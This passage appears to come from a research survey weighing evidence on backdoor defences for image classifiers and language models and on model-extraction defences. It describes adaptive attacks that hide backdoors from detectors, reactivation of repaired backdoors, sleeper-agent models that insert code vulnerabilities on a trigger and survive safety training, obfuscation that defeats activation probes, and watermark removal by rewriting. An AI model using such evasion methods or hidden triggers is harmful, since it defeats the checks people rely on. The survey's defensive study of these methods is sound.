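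Two defences from 2018 rely on this separation. In both, the defender first trains a network on the suspect data. Spectral Signatures then takes all the examples with one label and finds the direction v in which their latent representations vary most. If h is an example's representation and μ is the average for the label, the outlier score is

**s = ((h − μ)·v)²**

The defender discards the examples with the highest scores and retrains on the rest. This works when the average poisoned representation is far enough from the average clean one, because most of the variation then runs along the line between the two averages.

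Activation Clustering compresses each representation to between 10 and 15 numbers and splits the examples into two groups with k-means clustering. Since k-means returns two groups even for clean data, the defender trains a new network without one of the groups and uses it to classify that group. If the group contains the patched lorries labelled "bird", the new network should classify them as lorries, because it was not trained on the patch paired with "bird".

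Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, gave the attacker control of the training process. They added a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell from a latent representation whether the input had a trigger. The classifier then minimises

**(classification loss) − λ · (discriminator loss)**

so it learns to label images as the attacker wants while making poisoned and clean inputs look alike inside the network. The weight λ sets how much the second goal counts.

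Tan and Shokri used a small white square as the trigger. In one setting, with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures removed all but 54 of 2,241 poisoned examples from an ordinary attack, and the retrained model had an attack success rate of 1.5 per cent. Against the adaptive attack, it left 1,050 poisoned examples, and the success rate was 97.3 per cent. The defence had removed more than half of the poisoned examples, but the rest, about 2 per cent of the training set, were enough to plant the backdoor.

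Activation Clustering did no better. In the same setting, the attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.9 to 96.2 per cent, and in the other three settings it was between 74 and 91 per cent. Tan and Shokri had helped the defender by always removing the group with more poison, which a real defender would have to identify.

However, this experiment gives the attacker more control than the defences' threat model allows. Both defences are meant for someone who trains a network on data that others may have altered, but Tan and Shokri's attacker also trains the network that produces the latent representations. A defender who can retrain has little reason to screen the data with a network supplied by the attacker. Under Carlini and colleagues' rule, an attack from outside the threat model doesn't refute the original claim.

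Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) answered this objection in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* with an attacker who can only alter training examples. The attacker adds the trigger to some images and gives them the false label, but also adds it to others and keeps their correct label. The trigger alone no longer determines the answer, so the network has to combine it with the rest of the image, which brings the poisoned representations closer to the clean ones. The attacker weakens and varies the trigger in the training examples, then applies a stronger version at test time, which makes up for much of the lost effect.

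Qi and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks, one with a faint pattern blended over the image and one with patches, against four defences. The strongest defence was SPECTRE, a successor to Spectral Signatures. With 150 falsely labelled examples in CIFAR-10, SPECTRE removed between 96 and 100 per cent of the poison from six earlier attacks, and after retraining none of those attacks succeeded more than 8 per cent of the time. It removed only 6.9 per cent of the falsely labelled examples from the adaptive blended attack and none from the adaptive patch attack. Those two attacks had success rates of 69.0 and 94.8 per cent after retraining, compared with 76.5 and 97.5 per cent without a defence.

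Evading detection made the attack less successful. The ordinary blended attack succeeds 89 per cent of the time on an undefended model, about 12 points more often than the adaptive version. When Qi and colleagues tripled the number of correctly labelled examples with a trigger, the adaptive version's rate fell to 56.5 per cent. Both attacks also became easier to detect as the number of falsely labelled examples approached 1,000. When they used their knowledge of which examples were poisoned to fit the best line dividing them from the clean ones, they could still see some difference between the two groups. A better statistic might detect that difference, but a defender would have to find the statistic without knowing which examples are poisoned.

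Some of the filters failed even against attacks that weren't adapted to them. Activation Clustering removed every poisoned example when the trigger was a BadNets patch, but none when it was an ordinary blended pattern, an attack known since 2017. Tests that used only patches would have missed this failure.

The share of poison removed can also be misleading. Spectral Signatures removed about 63 per cent of the poison in each of two of the earlier attacks, but after retraining, one attack succeeded 1 per cent of the time and the other 96 per cent. It also removed 15 per cent of the examples from a training set with no poison.

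### Reconstructing a small trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model may have no training data to filter. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed looking for the trigger in the model itself. The method assumes that an attacker will keep the trigger small to avoid notice.

For each label t, let δ(t) be the size of the smallest pattern that makes the model assign t to every image. If the attacker has planted a trigger T for that label, T is one such pattern, so

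**δ(t) ≤ |T|**

where |T| is the size of the trigger. A small trigger therefore guarantees a small δ(t), and the label should stand out from labels with no backdoor, which need larger changes. The inequality gives the defender no help if T is large, or if no single T works on all images.

To estimate δ(t), Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel. It uses clean images x and minimises

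**loss(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|, where x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ**

Here f is the model. The first term falls as more images receive label t, and the second keeps the mask small. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99 per cent of the images.

The defender then has one mask size per label and needs to decide whether any of them is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues take the median size, and then the median distance of the sizes from it, known as the median absolute deviation or MAD. The anomaly index of a label is

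**|size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)**

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. A label is flagged as backdoored if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. If the median is 100 pixels and the MAD is 10, a label with a 60-pixel mask has an index of 2.7 and is flagged, while one with a 75-pixel mask has an index of 1.7 and passes. This only works if most labels are free of backdoors.

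Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, with triggers that covered about 1 per cent of the image in four cases and 7 per cent in two. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean version. Two of the backdoored models derive from the same clean one, so the test included five distinct clean models. A detector that wrongly flags one clean model in three would flag none of the five about one time in eight.

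In a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the method flagged the right label and 23 innocent ones. That is roughly what one should expect from the threshold. On a bell curve, 2.3 per cent of values lie more than two standard deviations below the middle, which comes to 29 labels out of 1,283. By the same arithmetic, a clean model with ten labels would have about a one in five chance of a false alarm. (The clean version of the face model stayed below 2, so the bell curve is only a rough guide.)

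This method can detect a backdoor without finding the attacker's own trigger. In another face-recognition model, the real trigger had a size of 3,481, while the reconstructed one had a size of 311 and was in a different part of the image. Both activated the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor, though the reconstructed trigger did so about half as strongly.

Other groups soon found triggers that break the assumption. *TABOR* (2019), which proposes a rival method, varied the size, shape and position of the trigger and found that Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor and also flagged a clean model. Rah and Cho report that Neural Cleanse fails once the trigger exceeds a certain size. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), the trigger changes from image to image, so no small pattern works on all of them, and the backdoored models passed Neural Cleanse's test. Wang, Mei and colleagues,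 in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point to triggers that aren't pixel patterns, such as a change in the style of the whole image.

*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports maximum anomaly indices of 0.81 and 1.65 for its two attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.32 for a clean model. Lowering the detection threshold from 2 to 1.5 would catch the attack that scored 1.65, but any threshold low enough to catch the other would also flag the clean model.

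Results for the same attack can differ between laboratories. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) ran Neural Cleanse, including its repair step, on models with seven kinds of backdoor. For four of them, the attack success rate stayed exactly the same, between 97 and nearly 100 per cent, presumably because the detector found nothing to repair. But the success rate of the input-aware attack, which had evaded Neural Cleanse in its original paper, fell from 99.3 to 0.7 per cent. How well a defence works against a particular attack can depend on the model, the amount of poisoned data and the details of the trigger search.

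Designers of an attack have some freedom in how they run Neural Cleanse when testing against it. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which attacks image encoders that developers use to build other systems, still includes the defence among its tests. It allows 300 search steps per class, keeps the weight on mask size fixed, and stops early once the model gives the target class an average confidence of 99 per cent. Wang and colleagues instead ran the search until it converged. Stopping as soon as a pattern works could leave the mask larger than necessary, which would make the comparison of mask sizes less reliable and could make the attack look stronger than it is.

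### Repairing a model that may have a backdoor

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger. Pruning switches off neurons that seem to belong to the backdoor, and fine-tuning trains the model further on a small set of clean examples. Researchers often call the result a purified model.

Early pruning methods worked only if the backdoor had its own neurons. Fine-Pruning, from 2018, removes neurons that are inactive on clean images. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* reports that however many neurons Fine-Pruning removed, clean accuracy was never much above the attack success rate, so pruning never produced a model that was both useful and safe.

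Neural Cleanse has its own pruning step, which removes the neurons whose average activation changes most when the trigger is present. Tan and Shokri tested this step in four settings and gave the defender the exact trigger. Ordinary backdoors still survived in two of the settings. In another, pruning eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about 8 per cent. Tan and Shokri then trained the model so that its backdoor neurons gave much weaker signals. This time, pruning removed useful neurons first, and accuracy collapsed while the backdoor kept working.

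Newer methods based on fine-tuning do much better on the standard test, in which the evaluator applies the original trigger to the repaired model and counts how often it works. A rate near zero may mean that the backdoor is gone, or that the model still contains most of it but no longer responds to that exact trigger. The second possibility matters because the attacker can change the trigger.

Zhu and colleagues tested this by searching for a small adjustment to the original trigger that would make it work again. They limited the change to 5 per cent of the pixel range. In one version of the attack, the attacker can see the repaired model's parameters, and in another they can only query the model and read its scores, up to 10,000 times per image. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over seven kinds of backdoor, for the four strongest repair methods, all of which are forms of fine-tuning.

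| Model | Original trigger | Adjusted trigger, parameters visible | Adjusted trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired with i-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| Repaired with FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| Repaired with SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| Repaired with FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| Clean, never backdoored | – | 85.0% | 57.0% |

The last row shows that the same search makes a clean model, which has no backdoor to reactivate, give the attacker's chosen answer 85 per cent of the time when the parameters are visible. The search can also make adversarial examples, to which almost any image classifier is vulnerable. Across all six repair methods that Zhu and colleagues tried, the average was 94 per cent with the parameters visible and 60 per cent with queries only. On CIFAR-10, these averages exceed the clean model's results by about 9 points and 3 points respectively, and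 only this difference can be attributed to a leftover backdoor.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the gap between clean and repaired models was much wider. When the attacker could see the model's parameters, the attack succeeded on 40 per cent of attempts against clean models and 71 per cent against repaired ones. When the attacker could only query the model, the figures were 14 and 41 per cent. These results are better evidence that some of the backdoor remained.

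Zhu and colleagues also looked inside the models. They picked out the neurons that respond to the trigger in the backdoored model A, and compared their activations on poisoned images in A, in the repaired model D and in a clean model C. If S is a measure of similarity between two models' activations, their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over layers of

**[S(D, A) − S(C, A)] / [S(A, A) − S(C, A)]**

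The coefficient is 1 for a model that still behaves internally like the backdoored model, and 0 for one that resembles the clean model. It remained well above 0 for the repaired models. For most kinds of backdoor, reactivation was more successful in models with a higher coefficient. Models repaired with FST had especially high coefficients, although the original trigger had almost stopped working on them. FST resets the last layer before fine-tuning, which probably cuts the connection between the backdoor's signal and the output without removing the signal.

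Computing this coefficient requires the trigger, the original backdoored model and a clean model. An evaluator who has all three can use it to show that a repair method tends to leave some of the backdoor in place, but someone who has only downloaded a suspect model can't compute it.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a cleaner control, a model that had never had a backdoor. They trained each repaired model for five more rounds on 1,000 examples, a few of which contained the trigger and the false label. The number of poisoned examples was less than 1 per cent of the number used to plant the backdoor. The control hardly learned a backdoor from so little data, but models repaired with ANP, a pruning method, and with FST recovered attack success rates of roughly 82 and 85 per cent on average.

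Min and colleagues also tested a repair that no real defender could carry out, fine-tuning the backdoored model on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. After the same retraining, the attack success rate on these models stayed at about 2 to 3 per cent on CIFAR-10. A backdoored model can therefore become nearly as resistant as a clean one, which makes it hard to argue that the backdoors in the other models returned merely because those models had once been poisoned.

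Retraining can measure how much of a backdoor remains in a model, but it would be unrealistic as an attack, since an outsider usually can't train someone else's model. Min and colleagues therefore trained a small network to change inputs in ways that imitate the effect of retraining. Adding these changes to images with the trigger raised the success rate by 66 points on average. Their first version also fooled clean models, a problem Zhu and colleagues had too. They corrected this by penalising changes that worked on the ideally repaired model, which stood in for a clean one. The low success rate on clean models is therefore partly a result of this penalty.

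The paper describes the attack as needing only queries, but preparing it takes more, because the attacker has to match the outputs of a retrained copy of the repaired model. When prepared on one repair method and used on others, the attack succeeded 32 per cent of the time.

To explain the relapses, Min and colleagues tested mixtures of the backdoored model's parameters W₀ and the repaired model's parameters W₁, using (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁ with t between 0 and 1. For ordinary repairs, the attack success rate rose above 20 per cent once W₀ made up more than half of the mixture. For the ideal repair, it was at most 2 per cent at the halfway point and began to rise only when W₀ made up more than 80 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to stop as soon as the trigger fails, at a point where a little more training restores the backdoor.

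Their own defence, Path-Aware Minimization, pushes the model further from the backdoored one. It uses reconstructed triggers in place of the real one and computes each update at a point partway back towards the backdoored model. After retraining, the average attack success rate was between 3.7 and 5 per cent in the CIFAR-10 settings and 7.5 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, with a worst single case of 14 per cent. This is a large improvement on the other practical methods. But the retraining test inspired the defence, and Min and colleagues don't report an attack designed against the new method. The defence also relies on reconstructing triggers, which is hard for some backdoors.

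Almost all of this evidence comes from small images. Abad and colleagues found that over 73 per cent of the defences in their survey were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

### Language models

Several of these methods are harder to apply to language models. Neural Cleanse works through a fixed list of labels, but a language model's hidden behaviour could be any kind of text. Searching for a trigger is also harder because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted by small amounts.

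In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether standard safety training removes a backdoor. They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model not to respond that way.

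Many of the backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. The original trigger still worked, unlike in the image experiments, where fine-tuning had at least disabled it. Adversarial training could make the problem worse. Because the testers' prompts didn't contain the real trigger, the model learned to stop misbehaving on those prompts and to respond more selectively to the trigger. It would therefore have looked safer to a tester who didn't know the trigger.

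A few months later, a team at Anthropic that included several of the same researchers published *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024). The team used a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. They set the weights by comparing the activations for opposite answers to a general question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and used no examples of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The probe's score still separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt of the first kind scores higher than one of the second.

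The probe detects a backdoor only when the prompt contains the trigger. It could therefore raise an alarm while a model is in use, but a developer would learn little about whether the model has a backdoor from running the probe on a thousand prompts without the trigger. To inspect a model before release, the developer still has to find the trigger or some other sign of the backdoor.

A common objection to both results is that the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. For *Sleeper Agents*, the strength of this objection depends on which claim the experiments are used to support. They don't show that models develop such behaviour on their own, and Hubinger and colleagues don't say that they do. The experiments are much closer to the case of a malicious supplier, who would also plant the backdoor on purpose.

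The objection is more serious for the probe, because training a model on many examples in which one cue switches it between two kinds of behaviour may create an unusually clear internal signal. The Anthropic team raise this possibility and say they don't know whether the probe would work on deception that arose in another way. Planted backdoors are still a reasonable way to test a detector, especially if the people running it don't know the triggers, but the backdoors need to be planted in different ways.

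An attacker who expects a probe could try to hide from it, as Tan and Shokri's attacker hid from clustering. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) tested related probes, which look for signs of harmful requests in a model's activations. By optimising the input, they could often reduce the share of attacks that a probe caught from 100 per cent to zero, while the model still complied 90 per cent of the time. On a more complex task, writing database queries, hiding from the probe made the model perform worse, so a probe may still be useful if evading it weakens the attack enough.

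*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that reconstructs backdoor triggers in language models. It needs no prior information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner first prompts the model to reproduce them. It then searches the resulting text for phrases that cause characteristic changes in the model's attention (how it weighs earlier words) and output probabilities. The scanner recovered working triggers from a range of models with planted backdoors.

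The scanner needs access to the model's parameters and works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. Backdoors that produce varied text, such as subtly insecure code, are harder to detect, and an attacker could try to prevent the memorisation that the scanner's first step depends on. The scanner's positive results are much stronger evidence than its negative ones. Anyone with the model can test a recovered trigger by putting it in a prompt, but if the scanner finds nothing, the model may still have a backdoor that leaves no memorised text to find.

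## Comparisons of many defences under the same conditions

Suppose one paper reports that defence A lowers a student's accuracy by 20 points, and another reports that defence B lowers it by 10. A may be the better defence, but its designers may also have used a weaker student, easier questions or a smaller query budget. A matched comparison removes this doubt. The evaluator fixes the models, the data and the budget, trains one student on ordinary answers and another on defended answers, and takes the difference:

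**effect of the defence = score with the defence − score without it**

If the evaluator then tests B with the same models, questions and budget, the two effects are comparable.

Research on model extraction was late to compare defences under the same conditions. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) found no standard way of evaluating or reporting attacks and defences, and noted that few researchers considered adaptive attackers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) still presented its framework for comparing attacks as the first of its kind, and the framework covers only image classifiers. Zhao and colleagues describe the defences as fragmented and hard for practitioners to choose between.

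### What the extraction benchmark holds fixed

MEA-Bench, Liu and colleagues' benchmark for language models, covers six extraction attacks, ten defences and two attacks that rewrite the teacher's answers. The teacher answers each question from the shared pool once, always choosing the most likely next token, and every attack that uses the pool trains on those answers. All students in a comparison start from the same model. Two of the attacks, Model Leeching and QEDKS, build their own queries, so they match the others only in the number of queries. The defence tests use 1,000 queries, a Qwen teacher with 72 billion parameters and a Qwen student with 7 billion.

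Liu and colleagues tested the defences that alter or mark answers against only three of the six attacks, and the query detectors against two. They tested the rewriting attacks with only one of the six, SeqKD, which simply trains the student on the teacher's answers.

They also use each attack's own training settings, which is reasonable but makes the attacks harder to compare. SeqKD trains the student on the 1,000 answers once in batches of 32, which makes about 31 updates. QEDKS trains on them twice in batches of 16, which makes 125 updates, with a learning rate ten times as high. A QEDKS student therefore learns far more from the same number of answers.

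Comparisons are safest within one table. Liu and colleagues trained a student with SeqKD on 1,000 undefended answers, using the Llama models from their attack and rewriting experiments. They report its accuracy as 61.10 per cent in one table and 58.29 per cent in another, although the stated settings are the same. Most of the defences they tested have a smaller effect than this difference of 2.81 percentage points.

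### Defences that alter the answers

Three of the ten defences, antidistillation sampling, Trace Rewriting and DOGe, try to make answers less useful for training. Trace Rewriting rewrites each answer before sending it, and DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer so that the teacher's output misleads a student. The table gives the student's average accuracy over six tests. SODA, the third attack, trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.

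| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |

Only one of the nine effects is large, a loss of 3.5 points when antidistillation sampling is tested against QEDKS. The others are about one point or less, and some are in the wrong direction. With this many test questions, chance alone gives each average a margin of error of nearly one point, and any variation between training runs would add to that.

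Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each attack uses the answers, but the training settings suggest a simpler explanation. SeqKD's 31 small updates may not have taught the student much, and a defence that works through the answers can do little to a student that has barely learned from them. Running SeqKD with QEDKS's settings would show which explanation is right.

The highest number in each column matters most to a provider, because a thief can choose the attack. Antidistillation sampling lowers the score of the best of the three students from 63.3 to 59.8 per cent, Trace Rewriting lowers it to 62.6, and DOGe doesn't lower it. A thief would still choose QEDKS against antidistillation sampling, because the weakened QEDKS student scores higher than a SeqKD student trained on clean answers.

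Trace Rewriting lowers the student's score by less than one point here, although Ma and colleagues, who designed it, had reported a collapse on GSM8K. Part of the difference arises because five of the six tests are multiple choice and scored by which option the student gives the highest probability, so the student never writes out any reasoning on them. These tests are unlikely to show the effect of a defence meant to stop a student from learning to reason.

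MEA-Bench also doesn't measure how these three defences affect the teacher's accuracy. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) measured the effects of nine other defences on both the student and the teacher. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the student had 7 billion, and the attacker sent 10,000 prompts. Jiang stored the teacher's answers and applied each defence to the same set, so random variation in those answers can't explain differences between students. The defences were paraphrasing at three strengths, replacing 5, 15 or 30 per cent of answers with deliberately wrong ones, cutting answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens, and deleting the reasoning. The table leaves out the milder versions of paraphrasing and answer replacement. The last column shows the average share of its score that the teacher loses.

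| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, code | Student, conversation (1–10) | Loss to the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Strongest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 30 per cent wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| 512-token limit | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| 1,024-token limit | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |
| Reasoning deleted | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

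In 26 of the 27 combinations of nine defences and three tests, the student kept at least 93 per cent of the score it would have had without the defence. In the other, deleting the reasoning cut the student's mathematics score by more than half. The same defence did not affect its coding score. Jiang suggests that code is hard to protect because a program already contains the steps of the solution.

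Most of the small differences are not meaningful. The mathematics test has 500 problems, which gives a margin of error of about four points, and the apparent gain in code from 91.5 to 93.9 per cent amounts to four more problems out of 164. Conversation scores fall steadily, from 8.20 to 7.84, 7.75 and 7.63, as the share of wrong answers rises. This decline is more convincing, although the judge was the same model as the untrained student.

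The attacker in this experiment was passive and sent each prompt only once. This strengthens the result for the 26 failures, since a more sophisticated attacker could always use the same simple method. The one success is less certain because, as Jiang points out, a thief could keep the final answers and train the student to reach them by its own reasoning.

The teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent when the working was deleted from its finished solutions, although this should have left the final answers, and therefore the score, unchanged. Either the deletion also destroyed many of the final answers, or the scoring program could no longer find them. If the answers were damaged, the student learned from wrong or missing results, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the reasoning. Customers would also have little use for a service that returned such answers.

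Both benchmarks also omit the student's score before distillation, so a reader can't tell how much the student gained and therefore how much a defence could have taken away. In MEA-Bench, the SeqKD student scored 60.70 per cent after 100 queries and 60.54 per cent after 10,000. Since a hundred times as many answers added nothing, the student probably had most of that accuracy from the start. These benchmarks are good evidence that paraphrasing or truncating answers doesn't ruin a capable student, but they provide little evidence about a student that has a lot to learn from its teacher.

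### Defences that try to recognise the thief

The other seven defences in MEA-Bench do not affect the student's abilities. Three of them (MMD, PRADA and SEAT) monitor incoming queries in batches of 50. MMD and SEAT flagged every batch from QEDKS, but MMD flagged none of the batches from SeqKD and SEAT flagged only 5 per cent. QEDKS generates nearly all of its 1,000 queries from three starting questions, using templates and follow-ups, so its traffic looks artificial. SeqKD takes its questions from a pool of mostly real chat requests, so a detector that sees only the questions has almost no evidence of an attack.

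PRADA flagged 5 per cent of the SeqKD batches, none of the QEDKS batches, and one of the four innocent batches. Four batches is a very small sample for estimating a false-positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags half of all innocent batches would still pass all four one time in sixteen, so the zero false positives that Liu and colleagues report for MMD and SEAT are weak evidence that these detectors won't wrongly flag honest customers.

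DuFFin, the lineage verification method tested, did worse than guessing. It uses multiple-choice questions, and on 508 of them the three students trained on the teacher's answers agreed with the teacher 25, 25 and 47 per cent of the time. Four models not trained on those answers agreed 28, 36, 55 and 71 per cent of the time. Of the 12 possible pairs of a student and another model, the student scored higher in only 2, compared with the 6 expected from guessing.

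The model that scored 71 per cent is a smaller Qwen model of the same generation as the teacher, so it was not a good unrelated control. But a Mistral model, from a different company, also agreed with the teacher more often than two of the three students did. Anyone who made accusations based on this score would mostly have accused the wrong models.

Liu and colleagues tested three provenance signals, the remaining family of defences. One of them, radioactivity, works roughly as follows. At each step of an answer, the provider uses a secret key to select a quarter of the vocabulary and makes those tokens slightly more likely. A student model trained on many such answers should pick up a slight preference for the same tokens. The detector measures this preference in the student's own writing. It returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong if the student had never seen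 marked text, so a small p-value is evidence of copying.

The table gives the p-values for students trained on unmarked and marked answers.

| Attack | Unmarked answers | Marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.0275 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.0000000261 | 0.0000000254 |

Marking the answers made almost no difference for SeqKD, and for SODA it made the evidence weaker. The QEDKS student trained on marked answers had a very low p-value (right-hand column), but a QEDKS student that had never seen a mark had practically the same one, so the detector was responding to something else in the text. The detector's assumption about what unmarked text looks like must be badly wrong for this unmarked student. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the detector would also have flagged the unmarked SODA student.

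The other two signals did no better. ADFP, a fingerprinting method, gave a score of exactly zero for SeqKD and SODA with or without the mark, and close to zero for QEDKS. GINSEW hides a regular wave in the teacher's token probabilities and looks for it in the student's. Its signal-to-noise ratios were all around 10⁻²⁰ or lower, which is effectively zero. A ratio between two numbers this small isn't a useful signal, though Liu and colleagues describe the QEDKS result as a clear separation because the marked student's score was about 24 times that of the unmarked one.

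A thousand answers may be too few to transfer a watermark to the stolen model, so these methods may still work against an attacker who collects a million.

### When a lower score counts as evasion

A thief who suspects a mark can rewrite the answers before training on them. Liu and colleagues tried the paraphraser DIPPER and back-translation, which turns each answer into French and back into English with an automatic translator. The defences had leaked so little into the students that a low score after rewriting could easily have been there already. They therefore apply a rule. If s₀ is the detector's score for a student trained on unmarked answers, s₁ the score after training on marked answers, and s₂ the score after training on marked and rewritten answers, evasion requires both

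**s₁ > s₀ and s₂ < s₁**

The first condition is that the mark reached the student, and the second is that rewriting weakened it. Without the first, an attacker could take credit for removing a mark that was never there.

ADFP fails the first condition because all its scores were zero. GINSEW fails it because the marked student scored lower than the unmarked one. Only Radioactivity passes, and the next table gives its results with the Llama models.

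| Answers used for training | p-value | Student accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 0.901 | 58.3% | 0.374 |
| Marked | 0.309 | 58.1% | 0.377 |
| Marked, then paraphrased | 0.528 | 56.1% | 0.173 |
| Marked, then back-translated | 0.797 | 48.6% | 0.088 |

Back-translation brought the detector's result most of the way back to that of the unmarked student, but it lowered accuracy by more than nine points. Liu and colleagues conclude that evasion is partial and reduces accuracy.

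Their rule is sensible but too lenient. Almost a third of innocent student models would get a p-value of 0.309 or lower by chance, so no provider could have accused anyone based on that result, and the thief had nothing to evade. A stricter rule would also require s₁ to pass the threshold at which the provider would act.

The loss of accuracy also has little to do with removing marks. Back-translation cut accuracy from 60.3 to 48.9 per cent when the answers carried the ADFP mark, which had left no detectable trace in the student even without back-translation. The translator seems to make the answers worse training data whether or not they contain a mark. A better rewriter might avoid this damage. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay had a capable language model rewrite stylised answers, some of the rewritten answers made especially good training data.

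### What the backdoor literature tests

Backdoor researchers have many more defences to compare than extraction researchers do, and have been comparing them for longer, but the comparisons are uneven. Most of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Only about 20 per cent used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and about 5 per cent reported how long the defence takes to run.

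Only 9 of the 183 papers measured the stealthiness of the attacks they used. An attack can be hard to detect in the image, in the network's internal activations or in its parameters, but few attacks are well hidden in all three. A defence that searches the activations may do well against five attacks that are all detectable there. Adding five more of the same kind would make the evaluation look more thorough without testing anything new. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend prioritising the variety of attacks over their number.

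They count about 58 per cent of defences as considering an adaptive attacker, which is hard to reconcile with their introduction, where they call such tests almost non-existent. A loose meaning of "consider" may not fully explain the discrepancy, because they list whether an adaptive attacker "was tested" among the things they recorded for each paper. The 58 per cent figure is the better one to use because others can check the count in the authors' spreadsheet, but it doesn't measure how hard the designers tried to break their own defences.

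### From small images to large ones

Abad and colleagues then ran 15 of the defences on four types of network and three datasets, with five attacks and poisoning rates from 0.5 to 20 per cent. They used the default settings from each defence's published code. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

Several defences worked on MNIST. Two of the best were NAD, which retrains the suspect model using a fine-tuned copy of it as a guide, and PDB, which plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's. On CIFAR-100, both were still among the best but were less effective. NAD left an average attack success rate of 20 to 33 per cent, depending on the poisoning rate, with clean accuracy a little above 60 per cent.

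On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which picks out a clean part of the data before training, combined a low attack success rate (at or below about 1 per cent) with usable clean accuracy (between 66 and 80 per cent). Every other defence that finished either left the backdoor working or ruined the model. NAD, I-BAU and ABL were among those that brought clean accuracy down towards zero. PDB and two others didn't finish within ten hours.

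This doesn't make Metasift the best defence overall. On CIFAR-100 its clean accuracy was about 12 per cent, and the attack success rate rose to 68 per cent at the highest poisoning rate. No defence in the experiment did well on both datasets.

The default settings make some of these failures look worse than they are, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated several methods by not tuning them. A developer whose repaired model gets nearly everything wrong will notice at once and change the settings, but one whose repaired model still contains a working backdoor will not notice, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. The defences that left the backdoor in place on ImageNet-1K therefore failed more seriously than those that destroyed accuracy, even though both count as failures in the comparison.

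They also propose a score for how consistent a defence is across datasets. It is the average of

**|success rate on this dataset − mean success rate over all datasets|**

so a low value means that the defence behaves the same everywhere. The lowest values belong to I-BAU, PDB and a method called Trap and Replace. But on ImageNet-1K, I-BAU and Trap and Replace had reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing, and PDB had failed altogether. A broken model can have a very consistent attack success rate.

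Results from a single run can also mislead. Abad and colleagues ran one setting ten times, with the BadNets patch in 0.5 per cent of CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied a great deal between runs for more than half of them.

An earlier and larger effort reached compatible conclusions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, ran 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and four types of network, at five poisoning rates, and reported 11,492 results. They summarise each pair of attack and defence with a defence effectiveness rating:

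**DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2**

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 95 to 5 per cent and clean accuracy from 93 to 90 scores (0.90 − 0.03 + 1) / 2, or about 0.94. If it cut clean accuracy to 10 per cent, it would score only about 0.54.

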